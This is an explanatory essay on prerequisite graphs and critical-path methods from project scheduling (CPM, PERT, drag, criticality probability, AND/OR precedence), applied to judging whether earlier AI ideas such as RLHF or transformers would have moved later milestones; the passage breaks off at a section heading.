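# Prerequisite graphs and critical paths in the order of AI advances

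## What is a prerequisite graph, and what is its critical path?

A prerequisite graph is a diagram of advances in which an arrow from one advance to another means that the second needs the first. Project planners have used such diagrams since the late 1950s to work out which jobs determine when a chemical plant or a missile will be finished. In the history of artificial intelligence, the same diagram helps us judge whether any later advances would have come earlier if a given idea had come a year earlier.

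People ask this mostly about safety research, because some of it also makes AI more capable. In the discussion under the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, for example, people mostly argue about how much RLHF sped up AI progress. The order of advances matters too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that offensive AI capabilities may arrive before the defences against them.

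### The parts of the graph

Each node in the graph is an advance, which can be an idea, a body of data, or a machine that has become affordable. An arrow runs from each prerequisite to the advance that needs it. Each node has a duration, which is the time the advance takes once all its prerequisites are in place. The milestone is whichever node's date we want to explain, such as the arrival of a usable chat assistant.

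No advance can start before its last prerequisite is there. Its date is therefore its own duration plus the latest date among its prerequisites:

T(v) = d(v) + max T(u), over every u that v needs

Here T is the date of an advance and d its duration. An advance with no prerequisites in the graph arrives after its own duration, counted from month 0. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, gave essentially this rule and applied it from the start of a project to the end. They numbered the points of the diagram so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. This numbering rules out loops, in which an advance would be its own prerequisite.

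Because the formula takes a maximum, three prerequisites that arrive early do not make up for a fourth that arrives late. The formula also assumes that an advance needs all of its prerequisites, so it has to change when any one of several would be enough.

In an invented example, an architecture idea (a new design for a neural network) arrives in month 30. A training recipe needs that idea and takes 8 months, so it arrives in month 38. Affordable compute, the machines to train the network on, depends on neither and arrives in month 42. The milestone needs both the recipe and the compute, and takes 6 months once both are available. The compute arrives later, in month 42, so the milestone arrives in month 48.

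The critical path is the chain of prerequisites that finishes last and so sets the milestone's date. We can find it by starting at the milestone, stepping back to whichever prerequisite arrived last, and repeating from there. In the example this takes one step, from the milestone to affordable compute, which has no prerequisites of its own. The architecture idea and the recipe are not on the path.

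Slack is how much later an advance could arrive without delaying the milestone. We calculate it by working backwards from the milestone. The milestone itself takes 6 months of work, so for it to arrive in month 48, the recipe and the compute must both be ready by month 42. The recipe itself takes 8 months of work, so the architecture idea must be ready by month 34.

| Advance | Needs | Duration (months) | Arrives in month | Latest harmless month | Slack (months) |
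|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture idea | – | 30 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Training recipe | Architecture idea | 8 | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| Affordable compute | – | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Milestone | Recipe and compute | 6 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The architecture idea and the recipe share the same 4 months of slack, so if the architecture idea slips to month 34, the recipe has none left. Kelley and Walker, who called slack "float", distinguished two measures for this reason. Total float is how long a job can be delayed without delaying the end of the project, and it is what slack means here. Free float is how long a job can be delayed without delaying any later job either. The architecture idea has 4 months of total float but no free float, because any delay pushes the recipe back.

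Slack also depends on the choice of milestone. If the milestone is the recipe itself, perhaps because it made a new line of experiments possible on small machines, then the architecture idea is critical and compute is irrelevant. A claim that an idea "was on the critical path" is incomplete without a specified milestone.

Slack is how late an advance can come without delaying the milestone, but the question about AI ideas is whether an earlier advance would bring the milestone forward. An advance with slack would not. If the architecture idea had come in month 18, the milestone would still have come in month 48. An earlier advance on the critical path may bring the milestone forward, though how far depends on the rest of the graph.

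### Where the method came from

In December 1956 the engineer Morgan Walker joined a small study group at the chemical company DuPont. His instructions were little more than to see what he could do about scheduling. DuPont leased a UNIVAC computer from Remington Rand, and Walker took the problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at Remington Rand. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* (critical path method) that by the end of July 1957 the computer could schedule a small test project of 61 jobs. Their diagrams put the jobs on the arrows and the moments between jobs on the nodes. Putting the jobs on the nodes, as in the example above, is mathematically equivalent.

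The first live test was a $10 million chemical plant, which DuPont engineers broke down into 393 jobs and 156 design and delivery constraints. Kelley and Walker report that only about 10% of the jobs were critical, so speeding up only those jobs cost little. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official estimate at no extra cost, though they thought the difference might only reflect padding or error in that estimate. Cutting a further two months would have added 1% to the variable direct cost.

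Of the 156 deliveries, seven were critical. DuPont's regular schedulers had made their own list of critical deliveries early on, but it omitted three of the seven. They were professionals with the plans in front of them, which is a reason to be cautious when someone names the critical ideas in AI from memory. The 10% figure applies less well to AI, because the share of critical jobs depends on how finely planners divide the work and how many branches run in parallel.

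The US Navy developed nearly the same method independently. Its Special Projects Office, which managed the submarine-launched Polaris missile, began a study on 27 January 1958 with Lockheed's missile division and the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton. The result was PERT, at first short for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. In its *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), the office expected a network of more than 5,000 events. Because it is uncertain how long research will take, engineers gave optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates for each activity. According to the report, slack arises where several paths meet. In the example, the recipe has slack only because the milestone also needs compute. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) then described the system to other operations researchers in *Application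 of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*.

The name "critical path" came from the Navy's work on PERT. Kelley had called it the "main chain", and Kelley and colleagues say that neither he nor Walker had heard of PERT before early 1959. A later survey, *Project network models past, present, and future*, treats PERT and Kelley and Walker's method as essentially similar. Kelley and colleagues concluded that the time was ripe and that any number of people might have invented the method. If they are right, it would have appeared soon even without DuPont.

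PERT became famous along with the Polaris missile, but that is poor evidence that the method speeds up research. Sapolsky, who examined PERT's role in the programme, concluded that it had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, and that the Special Projects Office cultivated the myth that it had. His account casts doubt on how much the programme's managers relied on PERT, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the graph.

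### How a field of research differs from a planned project

The Navy Special Projects Office knew that research is hard to schedule because much of the work is intellectual and difficult to measure, there is little earlier experience on which to base an estimate, and unpredictable results keep forcing changes of plan. But Polaris had a director, a definite missile to deliver, and engineers whom the planners could ask how long their own jobs would take.

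AI research as a whole has no such plan. Nobody knows the full graph or directs the work, and nobody in 2015 was following a chart that ended with the chat assistants of the 2020s. *Application of operations research to development decisions*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, argued that spending even a development budget is not essentially a choice among specific end products. Research across an open field is even less like such a choice.

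The analyst picks a milestone after it has been reached and draws the graph backwards from it. Each arrow represents a counterfactual claim that without the first advance, the second would not have come when it did. Construction consultants make similar claims when a building is late and they reconstruct its critical path to settle who caused the delay. Critics, for instance in the Scottish case City Inn v Shepherd Construction (2007), object that errors are easy to make and that a single one can invalidate the whole reconstruction. An analyst of AI advances also lacks the plan and site diary that those consultants can consult.

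The lack of central direction also changes what a duration includes. On a well-run site, each critical job starts as soon as its prerequisites are done. In a research field, an advance may be possible for years before anyone attempts it, because the people who could do it are busy, doubtful or unaware that it is possible. The 8 months for the training recipe in the example therefore have to include the wait before somebody started on the problem as well as the work itself. A DuPont manager who saw that compute was critical could also have moved money to it at once. In AI, many companies and universities make that decision, and each sees part of the graph at best.

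### The AI advances in question

The terms below name the main candidates for nodes in a prerequisite graph of recent AI advances, and some related quantities.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by picking a word, adding it to the end and repeating.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the amount of training data, according to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that increasing compute tenfold tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, though this is an observed pattern, not a guarantee.

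The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading kind of network for language modelling before 2017. It reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory from each word to the next.

Attention lets a network processing one word draw information directly from other words in the text, weighting each by its relevance. The earliest well-known uses added it to LSTM-type networks.

The transformer is a 2017 network design that keeps attention but drops the running memory. This lets a computer process all the words of a passage at once during training, instead of one after another. Most large language models are transformers.

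A scaling recipe is a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) traces this work to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that Kaplan's group recommended growing the model much faster than the data, while Hoffmann's group recommended growing both at the same rate.

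A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of similar questions, because both are common in its training text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model further on people's judgements of its outputs. In the standard version, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some people use the term only for this procedure, and others use it for any reinforcement learning in which human reviewers supply the reward, an inconsistency that one commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* complains about.

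## How far does a milestone move when one advance comes early?

When a critical advance comes early, the milestone comes forward only until it is waiting for something else. To find that point, we compare the longest chain of prerequisites that passes through the advance with the longest chain that avoids it. The length of a chain is the sum of its durations, including the milestone's own. Let G be the difference:

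G = longest chain through the advance − longest chain avoiding it

Suppose the advance comes D months early because its own work took D months less, while every other duration stays the same. Every chain through the advance is now D months shorter, and every chain that avoids it is as long as before. The milestone has to wait for the longer of the two:

new date = max(longest chain through − D, longest chain avoiding)

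With a negative G, the avoiding chain set the old date and also sets the new one. With a positive G, the milestone comes forward month for month until the two chains are equally long, which takes G months, and then it stops. Therefore:

shift = min(D, G) if G is positive, and 0 otherwise

In the invented example, two chains lead to the milestone. The architecture idea (30 months), the recipe (8) and the milestone's own work (6) add up to 44 months. Affordable compute (42) and the milestone's own work (6) add up to 48.

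| Advance | Longest chain through it | Longest chain avoiding it | G | Slack | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture idea | 44 | 48 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Training recipe | 44 | 48 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Affordable compute | 48 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Milestone | 48 | none | 48 | 0 | 6 |

A negative G is the advance's slack with a minus sign in front. A positive G leads to the measure in the last column.

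### Drag

An advance's drag is the most a milestone could be brought forward if that advance came earlier and nothing else changed. It is the smaller of G and the advance's own duration, because a duration can't be cut below zero. Affordable compute took 42 months and was critical throughout, but its drag is only 4 months because, even if it had been available from the start, the milestone could not have been reached until the recipe was ready.

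The own-duration limit matters for short steps. Suppose the 42 months for compute consisted of 39 months designing chips and then 3 months building the machines. Both steps have a G of 4, so designing has a drag of 4 months, but building has a drag of only 3 because it takes only 3 months. Eliminating both steps would bring the milestone forward by 4 months, not 7, because they lie on the same chain, and once that chain is 4 months shorter, the recipe chain sets the date.

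The project-management writer Stephen Devaux developed the idea of drag long after the idea of slack. The Project Management Institute first included drag in its standard guide in November 2025. Drag is more useful than slack for judging whether having an idea earlier would have changed anything.

### Two advances that come early together

If the architecture idea comes 10 months early, in month 20, the recipe follows in month 28. The milestone still depends on compute, which arrives in month 42, so it stays in month 48. If only compute comes 10 months early, in month 32, the milestone depends on the recipe, which arrives in month 38. The milestone then arrives in month 44, 4 months early. If both the idea and compute come 10 months early, the recipe arrives in month 28, compute in month 32 and the milestone in month 38, 10 months early.

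| What comes early | By 2 months | By 4 months | By 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture idea alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute alone | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Getting the architecture idea early doesn't move the milestone by itself, and getting compute early moves it forward 4 months, but getting both early moves it forward 10. The extra 6 months appear only once compute has come forward by more than its G of 4 months, because until then the architecture idea still has slack and getting it earlier adds nothing.

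This makes it hard to divide the credit. If we move compute earlier first and then the architecture idea, the idea accounts for 6 of the 10 months. If we move the idea first, it accounts for none and compute accounts for all 10. Averaging over the two orders gives the idea 3 months and compute 7, but that average is only a convention for sharing credit. Two historians could therefore agree on every date in the graph and still disagree about how much the idea mattered, if only one of them assumes that computers also got cheaper sooner.

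### Which other dates an early advance moves

An advance off the critical path can change the dates of other advances as well as its own. In the example, the architecture idea brings the recipe forward by the full 10 months, because the idea was the last prerequisite the recipe needed. Anything else held up only by the recipe would come forward too.

The same formula gives the size of the shift, with the recipe as the milestone. Suppose the recipe also needs a dataset that arrives in month 24. With the original dates, the dataset doesn't affect when the recipe arrives, because work on the recipe can't start until the architecture idea arrives in month 30. The longest chain to the recipe through the idea is 38 months, and the longest chain that avoids the idea is 24 + 8 = 32 months, so G is 6. If the idea comes 10 months early, in month 20, work on the recipe still can't start until the dataset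 arrives in month 24, so the recipe arrives in month 32, 6 months earlier than before.

An off-path advance that comes early therefore moves its own date and the dates of later advances for which it is critical. Each date moves by at most G, which has a separate value for each pair of an advance and a milestone.

### Earlier and later are not mirror images

Delaying an advance can move a milestone by more than bringing it forward by the same amount. If compute comes 10 months late, the milestone slips by all 10 months, but if compute comes 10 months early, the milestone arrives only 4 months sooner. If the architecture idea comes 10 months late, the milestone slips by 6 months (the delay minus the slack), but having the idea early gains nothing. People often judge an idea's importance by imagining the field without it, or with it much delayed, which doesn't show how much an earlier discovery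 would have helped.

Delays from outside the critical path are common in practice. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, examined 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 activities in each, and counted the activities whose delay was longer than their slack. Their share had no clear relation to the size of the critical path (correlation −0.1). It depended on whether a late activity passed its delay on to more than one successor on average. The share was under 1% below that threshold and as high as 15% in some projects above it.

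One late prerequisite is enough to delay the next job, but an early one helps only if all the others are ready too. Gains therefore usually don't spread through a network the way delays can, so we can't treat these results about delays as evidence about early advances.

The finding that few activities in a large project network are critical does carry over to AI advances. Vazquez and colleagues found that the critical share fell roughly as the number of activities to the power −0.79, which makes it about 38 times smaller in a schedule of 10,000 activities than in one of 100. They explain this with a model in which a schedule grows in two ways. Planners either split an activity into two successive ones, which lengthens the critical path if the activity was on it, or duplicate it into two parallel ones, which doesn't. The model correctly predicts that the critical share falls, but it underestimates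 how fast. Its exponent should be no steeper than −q, where q is the proportion of duplications, and the values of q they estimated from real schedules lay between 0.1 and 0.5. Still, an advance picked at random from a large, finely divided graph is probably off the critical path.

### When the durations are uncertain

So far we have treated every duration as known. The publication dates of past AI advances are on record, but someone has to judge when the last prerequisite was in place and how long the remaining work took. For future advances, even the dates are guesses. When the durations are uncertain, G is uncertain too, and we can only ask how far the milestone moves on average.

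The criticality probability of an advance is the probability that it lies on the critical path, meaning that G is positive. The idea goes back at least to Van Slyke's *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (1963), which called it the "criticality index". Van Slyke thought PERT calculations misleadingly implied a single longest path, when any of several paths might turn out longest depending on how long the jobs took.

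To get the expected shift, imagine making the advance earlier little by little. The first small step moves the milestone if G is above 0. After x months of such steps, the next one moves it only if G is above x. Adding up all the steps from 0 to D gives:

expected shift = ∫₀ᴰ P(G > x) dx

For a small D, P(G > x) hardly changes between x = 0 and x = D, so the expected shift is about D times the criticality probability. If an idea with a criticality probability of 0.3 comes one month early, the milestone comes about 0.3 months early on average. For a larger D, this product overestimates the shift, because P(G > x) falls as x grows and another chain becomes more likely to determine the milestone's date.

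Take a case in which G is equally likely to be anywhere between −12 and 12 months, and the advance comes 6 months early. Then P(G > x) = (12 − x)/24, and

expected shift = ∫₀⁶ (12 − x)/24 dx = (72 − 18)/24 = 2.25 months

Suppose the advance comes 6 months early. Half the time G is negative and the milestone doesn't move. A quarter of the time G is between 0 and 6 months, and the milestone moves by 3 months on average. In the remaining quarter it moves by the full 6 months. The expected gain is therefore 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25 months, while the small-change rule gives 6 × 0.5 = 3 months. The expected gain in this case never exceeds 3 months, however early the advance comes, but a 6-month delay would push the milestone back by 3.75 months on average.

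An average of 2.25 months describes the result poorly, because the most likely outcome is that the milestone doesn't move. In *Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo Density Estimation via Conditioning*, L'Ecuyer, Puchhammer and Ben Abdellah (2019) make a general complaint about simulation studies that do thousands of runs but report only a mean, when users mostly want the whole distribution. This complaint applies more strongly to an idea in the past, because G had one particular value, and the criticality probability then measures the analyst's uncertainty about that value.

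Suppose the durations in the invented example are uncertain, with the architecture idea taking 24 to 36 months and compute taking 36 to 48. All values in each range are equally likely, and the two durations are independent. The averages are still 30 and 42 months, but the criticality probability is now 0.78 for compute and 0.22 for the architecture idea.

| What comes 10 months early | Shift with fixed durations | Expected shift with uncertain durations |
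|---|---|---|
| Architecture idea alone | 0 | 0.6 |
| Compute alone | 4 | 4.3 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The timing of the architecture idea now matters, because the idea might come late enough, or compute early enough, for the idea to delay the milestone. But multiplying the 10-month head start by the 0.22 probability that the idea is critical gives 2.2 months, nearly four times the true figure of 0.6. This method can be badly wrong when the head start is large.

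The advances with the highest criticality probabilities can also differ from those on a single critical path. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines an activity's criticality probability as the sum, over all the paths that contain it, of each path's probability of being the longest. An advance shared by many paths can therefore have a high criticality probability even if each path is unlikely to be the longest. In one of Van Slyke's small networks, an activity off the path with the longest average duration was critical 72% of the time, compared with 27% for the activities on that path. An early advance that feeds many possible routes to a milestone may therefore be more likely to bring the milestone forward than any advance on the single likeliest route.

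*On the sensitivity of project variability to activity mean duration* (1999) credits Williams with showing that criticality probability is not always informative or intuitively appealing. For example, if every route to the milestone passes through a certification that takes one week, the certification has a criticality probability of 1, but the limit on drag means that nobody can gain more than a week from it. The expected shift is a better guide if there is enough information to calculate it, because it accounts for both how likely the advance is to be critical and how much time there is to gain.

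### Why parallel chains make a milestone late

In the uncertain version of the example, the milestone's expected date is month 48.6, although putting the average durations into the graph gives month 48. The expected date is later because a milestone that needs several chains has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of several uncertain chains is usually slower than average.

Suppose a milestone needs two independent chains, each equally likely to take any time from 10 to 20 months. Each takes 15 months on average. The probability that one chain is done by month 10 + 10u, for u between 0 and 1, is u. The probability that both are done is u². The average of the later finish is therefore

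10 + 10 × ∫₀¹ (1 − u²) du = 10 + 10 × 2/3 ≈ 16.7 months

*Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Möhring, 2001) proves that an estimate of a milestone's expected date based on average durations can be too early but never too late. The estimate is the average length of the chain that is longest on average, and the milestone can't arrive before that chain is finished, however long each step takes. The estimate equals the expected date only if that chain is certain to be the longest.

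Construction schedulers call the effect "merge bias", the term used in ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, says that the mathematician Ray Fulkerson, then at RAND, criticised PERT's users for replacing uncertain job times with their averages, which always underestimated the project's expected length. Fulkerson's own method, in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, works through the diagram point by point. At each point it averages the possible latest arrival times, whereas the usual practice took the latest of the average times. The result is still an underestimate, but never a worse one than the usual practice gives.

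With more chains, the milestone comes later and each chain matters less. The table continues the case of independent chains that each take 10 to 20 months. The last column shows the most that the milestone's expected date can move forward if one whole chain finishes early. This is the difference between the expected time to finish all the chains and the expected time to finish all but that one.

| Number of chains | Expected date of the milestone | Criticality probability of each chain | Most that one early chain can gain |
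|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With ten chains, finishing one of them instantly brings the milestone forward by less than three days on average, while finishing all ten a month early brings it forward by a month. If an AI milestone needed many uncertain things at about the same time, it would be a mistake to look for the one idea that held it up, even though some chain did finish last.

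The size of the bias depends mainly on how close the chains are in length. Van Slyke simulated two chains, each with a variance of 1, and kept the longer one's average at 10. The expected finish was 10.56 when the shorter chain also averaged 10, 10.35 when it averaged 9.5, and 10.04 when it averaged 8. A rival chain that is on average two standard deviations shorter can therefore safely be left out. With ten equal chains, the expected finish rose to 11.65.

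Reported errors in PERT estimates of whole-project duration vary a lot. In an example from an Air Force handbook, Van Slyke found an expected duration of 67.0, while the PERT calculation gave 66.0, a negligible difference. The gap was wider when the same network had uniformly distributed durations (77.6 against 72). Yao and Chu tested 20 instances of a network with 100 nodes and 135 activities, and according to *Project Makespan Estimation* (2017), the PERT estimate of the mean was off by 24% on average.

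Using average durations can also underestimate or overestimate the shift. If G is uniform between −12 and 12, its average is 0, and a calculation with averages gives no gain from an early advance. The true expected gain from coming 6 months early is 2.25 months. If G is uniform between −2 and 10, its average is 4, and the same calculation gives a gain of 4 months for an advance that comes 4 months early. The true expected gain is 2.7 months, because another chain sometimes sets the milestone's date before the full 4 months are gained.

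All these figures for parallel chains assume that the chains are independent. Chains that share advances tend to be late together, which makes the bias smaller. In Van Slyke's simulations, two chains of five activities, with each activity averaging 10, had an expected finish of 51.2 when they shared no activities and 50.8 when they shared three. The durations of separate activities can also depend on each other. Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization*, point to evidence of strong dependence when activities share resources or when the same adverse event hits them all. Both conditions apply to AI research, whose projects draw on the same pool of researchers and supply of chips.

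Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid assuming independence by calculating the worst case under any pattern of dependence. If each of two chains has a 10% chance of missing a date, the milestone has a 19% chance of missing it if the chains are independent, 10% if they always miss it together, and 20% if they never miss it together, which is the worst case. For larger networks, they find the worst case with a linear program, which stays manageable if the durations are whole numbers in a limited range.

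### Why people simulate the graph

With known durations, a computer can find the critical path of a very large graph almost at once. With uncertain durations, exact calculation is intractable in general. Krivulin gives an example with only six activities in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures* (1993). Its completion time is

t = τ₁ + max(max(τ₂, τ₃) + τ₄, τ₃ + τ₅) + τ₆

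where each τ is the duration of one activity. The third activity appears in both branches of the outer maximum. If it runs late, both branches run late, so we can't treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. Krivulin notes that it is usually very difficult or impossible to write down the expected completion time even for a network this simple. In a large graph such overlaps are everywhere, and the number of chains can grow exponentially. Twenty successive stages with two parallel routes through each make more than a million chains.

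The general problem is #P-hard. A fast exact method for it would also solve a large family of counting problems quickly, such as counting the round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, and almost nobody expects such a method to exist. Hagstrom proved the #P-hardness result for project networks in 1988. Möhring's 2001 survey goes through the argument, which starts from a network of links that may fail. Each link becomes a job that takes a fixed time if the link works and no time if it fails. The fixed times are chosen so that every path from start to end has the same length when all its links work. The project then takes that full length exactly when at least one path is unbroken. The probability of that finish date is therefore the reliability of the original network, and computing that reliability was already known to be #P-complete.

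The calculation stays hard even when the durations are simplified. *Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (Meyer, Esparza and Offtermatt, 2018) shows that, in a model of business processes, the expected time is #P-hard to compute even if every step takes 0 or 1 units of time and every probability is 1 or 1/2. *The Complexity of Computing Path Length Distributions with Edges i.i.d. Random* (Ando, 2026) proves that computing the distribution of the longest path stays #P-hard when all durations are independent and follow the same uniform, exponential, gamma, normal or Cauchy distribution.

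These results cover the worst case, and many actual graphs are easier. If a graph consists only of steps in a row and separate branches that rejoin, as the invented example does, a computer can work through it piece by piece, adding the durations of consecutive steps and taking the maximum where branches meet. Meyer and colleagues computed the exact expected time of all 642 workflows in a standard benchmark collection, taking milliseconds for each. Ando also gives an exact method for graphs that are close to being trees. The bound on its running time is n^(2k² + 2k + 2), where n is the number of points and k, the treewidth, measures how far the graph is from a tree. For k = 3 the bound is already n²⁶, so the method is only of theoretical interest.

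In practice people simulate. In each run, they draw a random duration for every advance and record which advances are on the critical path. The share of runs in which an advance is on the path estimates its criticality probability. Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 runs put this estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. In 1963, that many runs took an IBM 7090 between 5 and 20 minutes for a network of 200 activities. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* calls simulation clearly the most appropriate method for assessing how long a project will take.

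To get the expected shift from the same runs, we compute G in each run, take the smaller of D and G (or 0 if G is negative), and average the results. Wan, Fu and Marcus use a closely related quantity to get more information from each run. They set the activity's own duration to zero, measure the longest chain through it, and subtract that length from the length of the longest chain avoiding it. The activity is critical if its real duration is above this threshold. In the invented example, the threshold for compute is 44 − 6 = 38 months. If compute is equally likely to take anywhere from 36 to 48 months, the run contributes a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, instead of a yes or no.

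Computation is not an obstacle for a graph of a few dozen AI advances, but the durations are a greater worry. Van Slyke warned that simulation needs even more information about durations than PERT does, because it depends on the whole shape of each distribution, not only its mean and variance. The rankings of advances by criticality may be more reliable than the dates. When Van Slyke ran the handbook network with three differently shaped distributions, the expected duration ranged from 67 to 78, but the same activities had high criticality each time.

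## What if an idea can be replaced, or only makes a milestone cheaper?

For many AI ideas, an arrow in a prerequisite graph is too strong a claim. Another method might have done the same job a little later, or the idea might only have made the milestone cheaper, so that people without it could still have reached it by spending more on computers. In both cases, the rules for how far a milestone moves have to change.

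### When any one of several advances is enough

Alternative prerequisites are advances of which any one is enough for the next step. Möhring, Skutella and Stork (2004), in *Scheduling with AND/OR precedence constraints*, studied graphs that mix them with ordinary prerequisites. In such a graph an AND requirement means waiting for every advance on a list, and an OR requirement means waiting for any one of them. Erlebach, Kääb and Möhring (2003), in *Scheduling AND/OR-Networks on Identical Parallel Machines*, give the date rule. An AND requirement takes the latest date on its list, as before, while an OR requirement takes the earliest:

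T(v) = d(v) + min T(u), over the alternatives u

Suppose a milestone needs a way to train very deep networks, and either of two methods would work. One arrives in month 24 and the other in month 30. If nothing else delays the milestone, it is reached in month 24, as soon as the first method is available.

| Change | First method | Second method | Milestone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 24 | – |
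| First method never arrives | never | 30 | 30 | 6 months later |
| Second method 5 months early | 24 | 25 | 24 | none |
| Second method 10 months early | 24 | 20 | 20 | 4 months earlier |
| First method 10 months early | 14 | 30 | 14 | 10 months earlier |

Speeding up the second method doesn't bring the milestone forward until it has made up the 6-month gap. After that, each extra month saved brings the milestone forward by a month. A delay to the first method pushes the milestone back by 6 months at most, because the second method can then take its place.

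Delaying an ordinary prerequisite can set a milestone back by more than getting it early by the same amount would bring the milestone forward. The reverse is true when another method could take its place. Anyone who judges the first method by imagining the field without it will conclude that it saved 6 months, although having it 10 months sooner would have brought the milestone forward by 10 months.

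The 6-month figure is also correct only if the second method can be put to use just as quickly. If it needs 3 months of extra work first, losing the first method causes a 9-month delay. The date of the second method is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because people have less reason to look for another method once one works. The second method may have arrived in month 50, or not at all, even if researchers without the first would have had it by month 30. For example, the delay from losing RLHF depends on when a substitute would have been good enough if nobody had had RLHF.

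Alternatives often come as packages of ideas that are all needed together. *Parameterized complexity of scheduling unit-time jobs with generalized precedence constraints* (Büsing, Draeger and Mathwieser, 2025) gives the example of a village with several escape routes, all blocked by debris. Rescuers need to clear only one route, but they have to remove every obstacle on it. Similarly, a package is complete when its last idea arrives, and the milestone's date is the earliest date on which any package is complete. An idea in a slower package can arrive years early without any effect if another part of that package is still missing.

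Alternatives make some loops possible, which an ordinary graph rules out. If each of two methods is easy to work out from the other, each is an alternative prerequisite of the other. A graph with such a loop can still be workable, as Erlebach and colleagues note, but at least one of the methods has to be reachable by some other route.

When dates are uncertain, a milestone arrives earlier on average if any of several methods can reach it, and later if several chains must all finish first. If two independent methods are each equally likely to arrive at any time from month 10 to month 20, the earlier one arrives in month 13.3 on average. With ten such methods, the first arrives in month 10.9 on average, and losing any one of them delays that average by less than three days. Having ten methods doesn't protect against a delay in a dataset they all need.

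### What "critical" means when there are alternatives

Erlebach and colleagues turn a graph with alternatives into an ordinary one by keeping, for each OR requirement, an alternative that came first and deleting the rest. The dates stay the same, and the new graph has a critical path. But using it to predict the effects of changes gives wrong results. If the graph keeps only the month-24 method, delaying that method by 10 months appears to delay the milestone by 10 months, when the true figure is 6. A historian who draws only the methods that people used makes the same simplification.

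Kääb's *Scheduling with AND/OR-Networks* instead defines criticality by how changes in job durations affect when the project ends. A set of jobs is cut-critical if shortening all of them slightly makes the project end earlier, but shortening only some of them does not. A set is delay-critical if lengthening all of them slightly makes the project end later, but lengthening only some of them does not. A job is critical if it belongs to at least one set of either kind.

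Suppose two ideas both arrive in month 24. If either one is enough for the milestone, each is cut-critical by itself, because speeding up one brings the milestone forward. They are delay-critical only as a pair, because the milestone slips only if both are late. If the milestone needs both ideas, each is delay-critical by itself, and they are cut-critical only as a pair.

Kääb shows that a job can be critical in one sense and not at all in the other. In an invented example, methods A and B both arrive in month 24. The milestone needs two further steps of 6 months each, one that can use either method and one that can use only B, so it arrives in month 30. If A arrives 2 months earlier and the B-only step takes 2 months less, the milestone arrives in month 28, so A and the B-only step are together cut-critical. But losing or delaying A would not delay the milestone, because the first step can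 use B and the second has to wait for B anyway.

Finding one critical set is easy, but Kääb proves that deciding whether a particular job belongs to any critical set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. We can still learn how far a milestone moves when one idea comes 10 months early by changing that idea's date and recalculating the rest, which a computer can do quickly.

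### Ideas that only lower the cost

Many AI ideas let people reach a given level of performance with less training compute but are not strictly necessary for reaching it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It is unlikely that all 36 were indispensable.

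The usual measure of such an idea is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) states that an idea that halves the compute has a gain of 2.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare a model's performance with and without an idea, keeping training compute fixed at C. They then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the better result without the idea. The gain is C′/C.

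Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers, so many are lower bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The gain depends on the test. Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of about 5 on general science and engineering benchmarks but more than 67 on mathematics.

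The gain from an idea can also depend on the amount of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes ideas that help at any scale from compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For a given milestone, the relevant gain is the one at the scale where people would have reached the milestone without the idea. A small experiment may greatly underestimate this gain.

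### How much time a gain is worth

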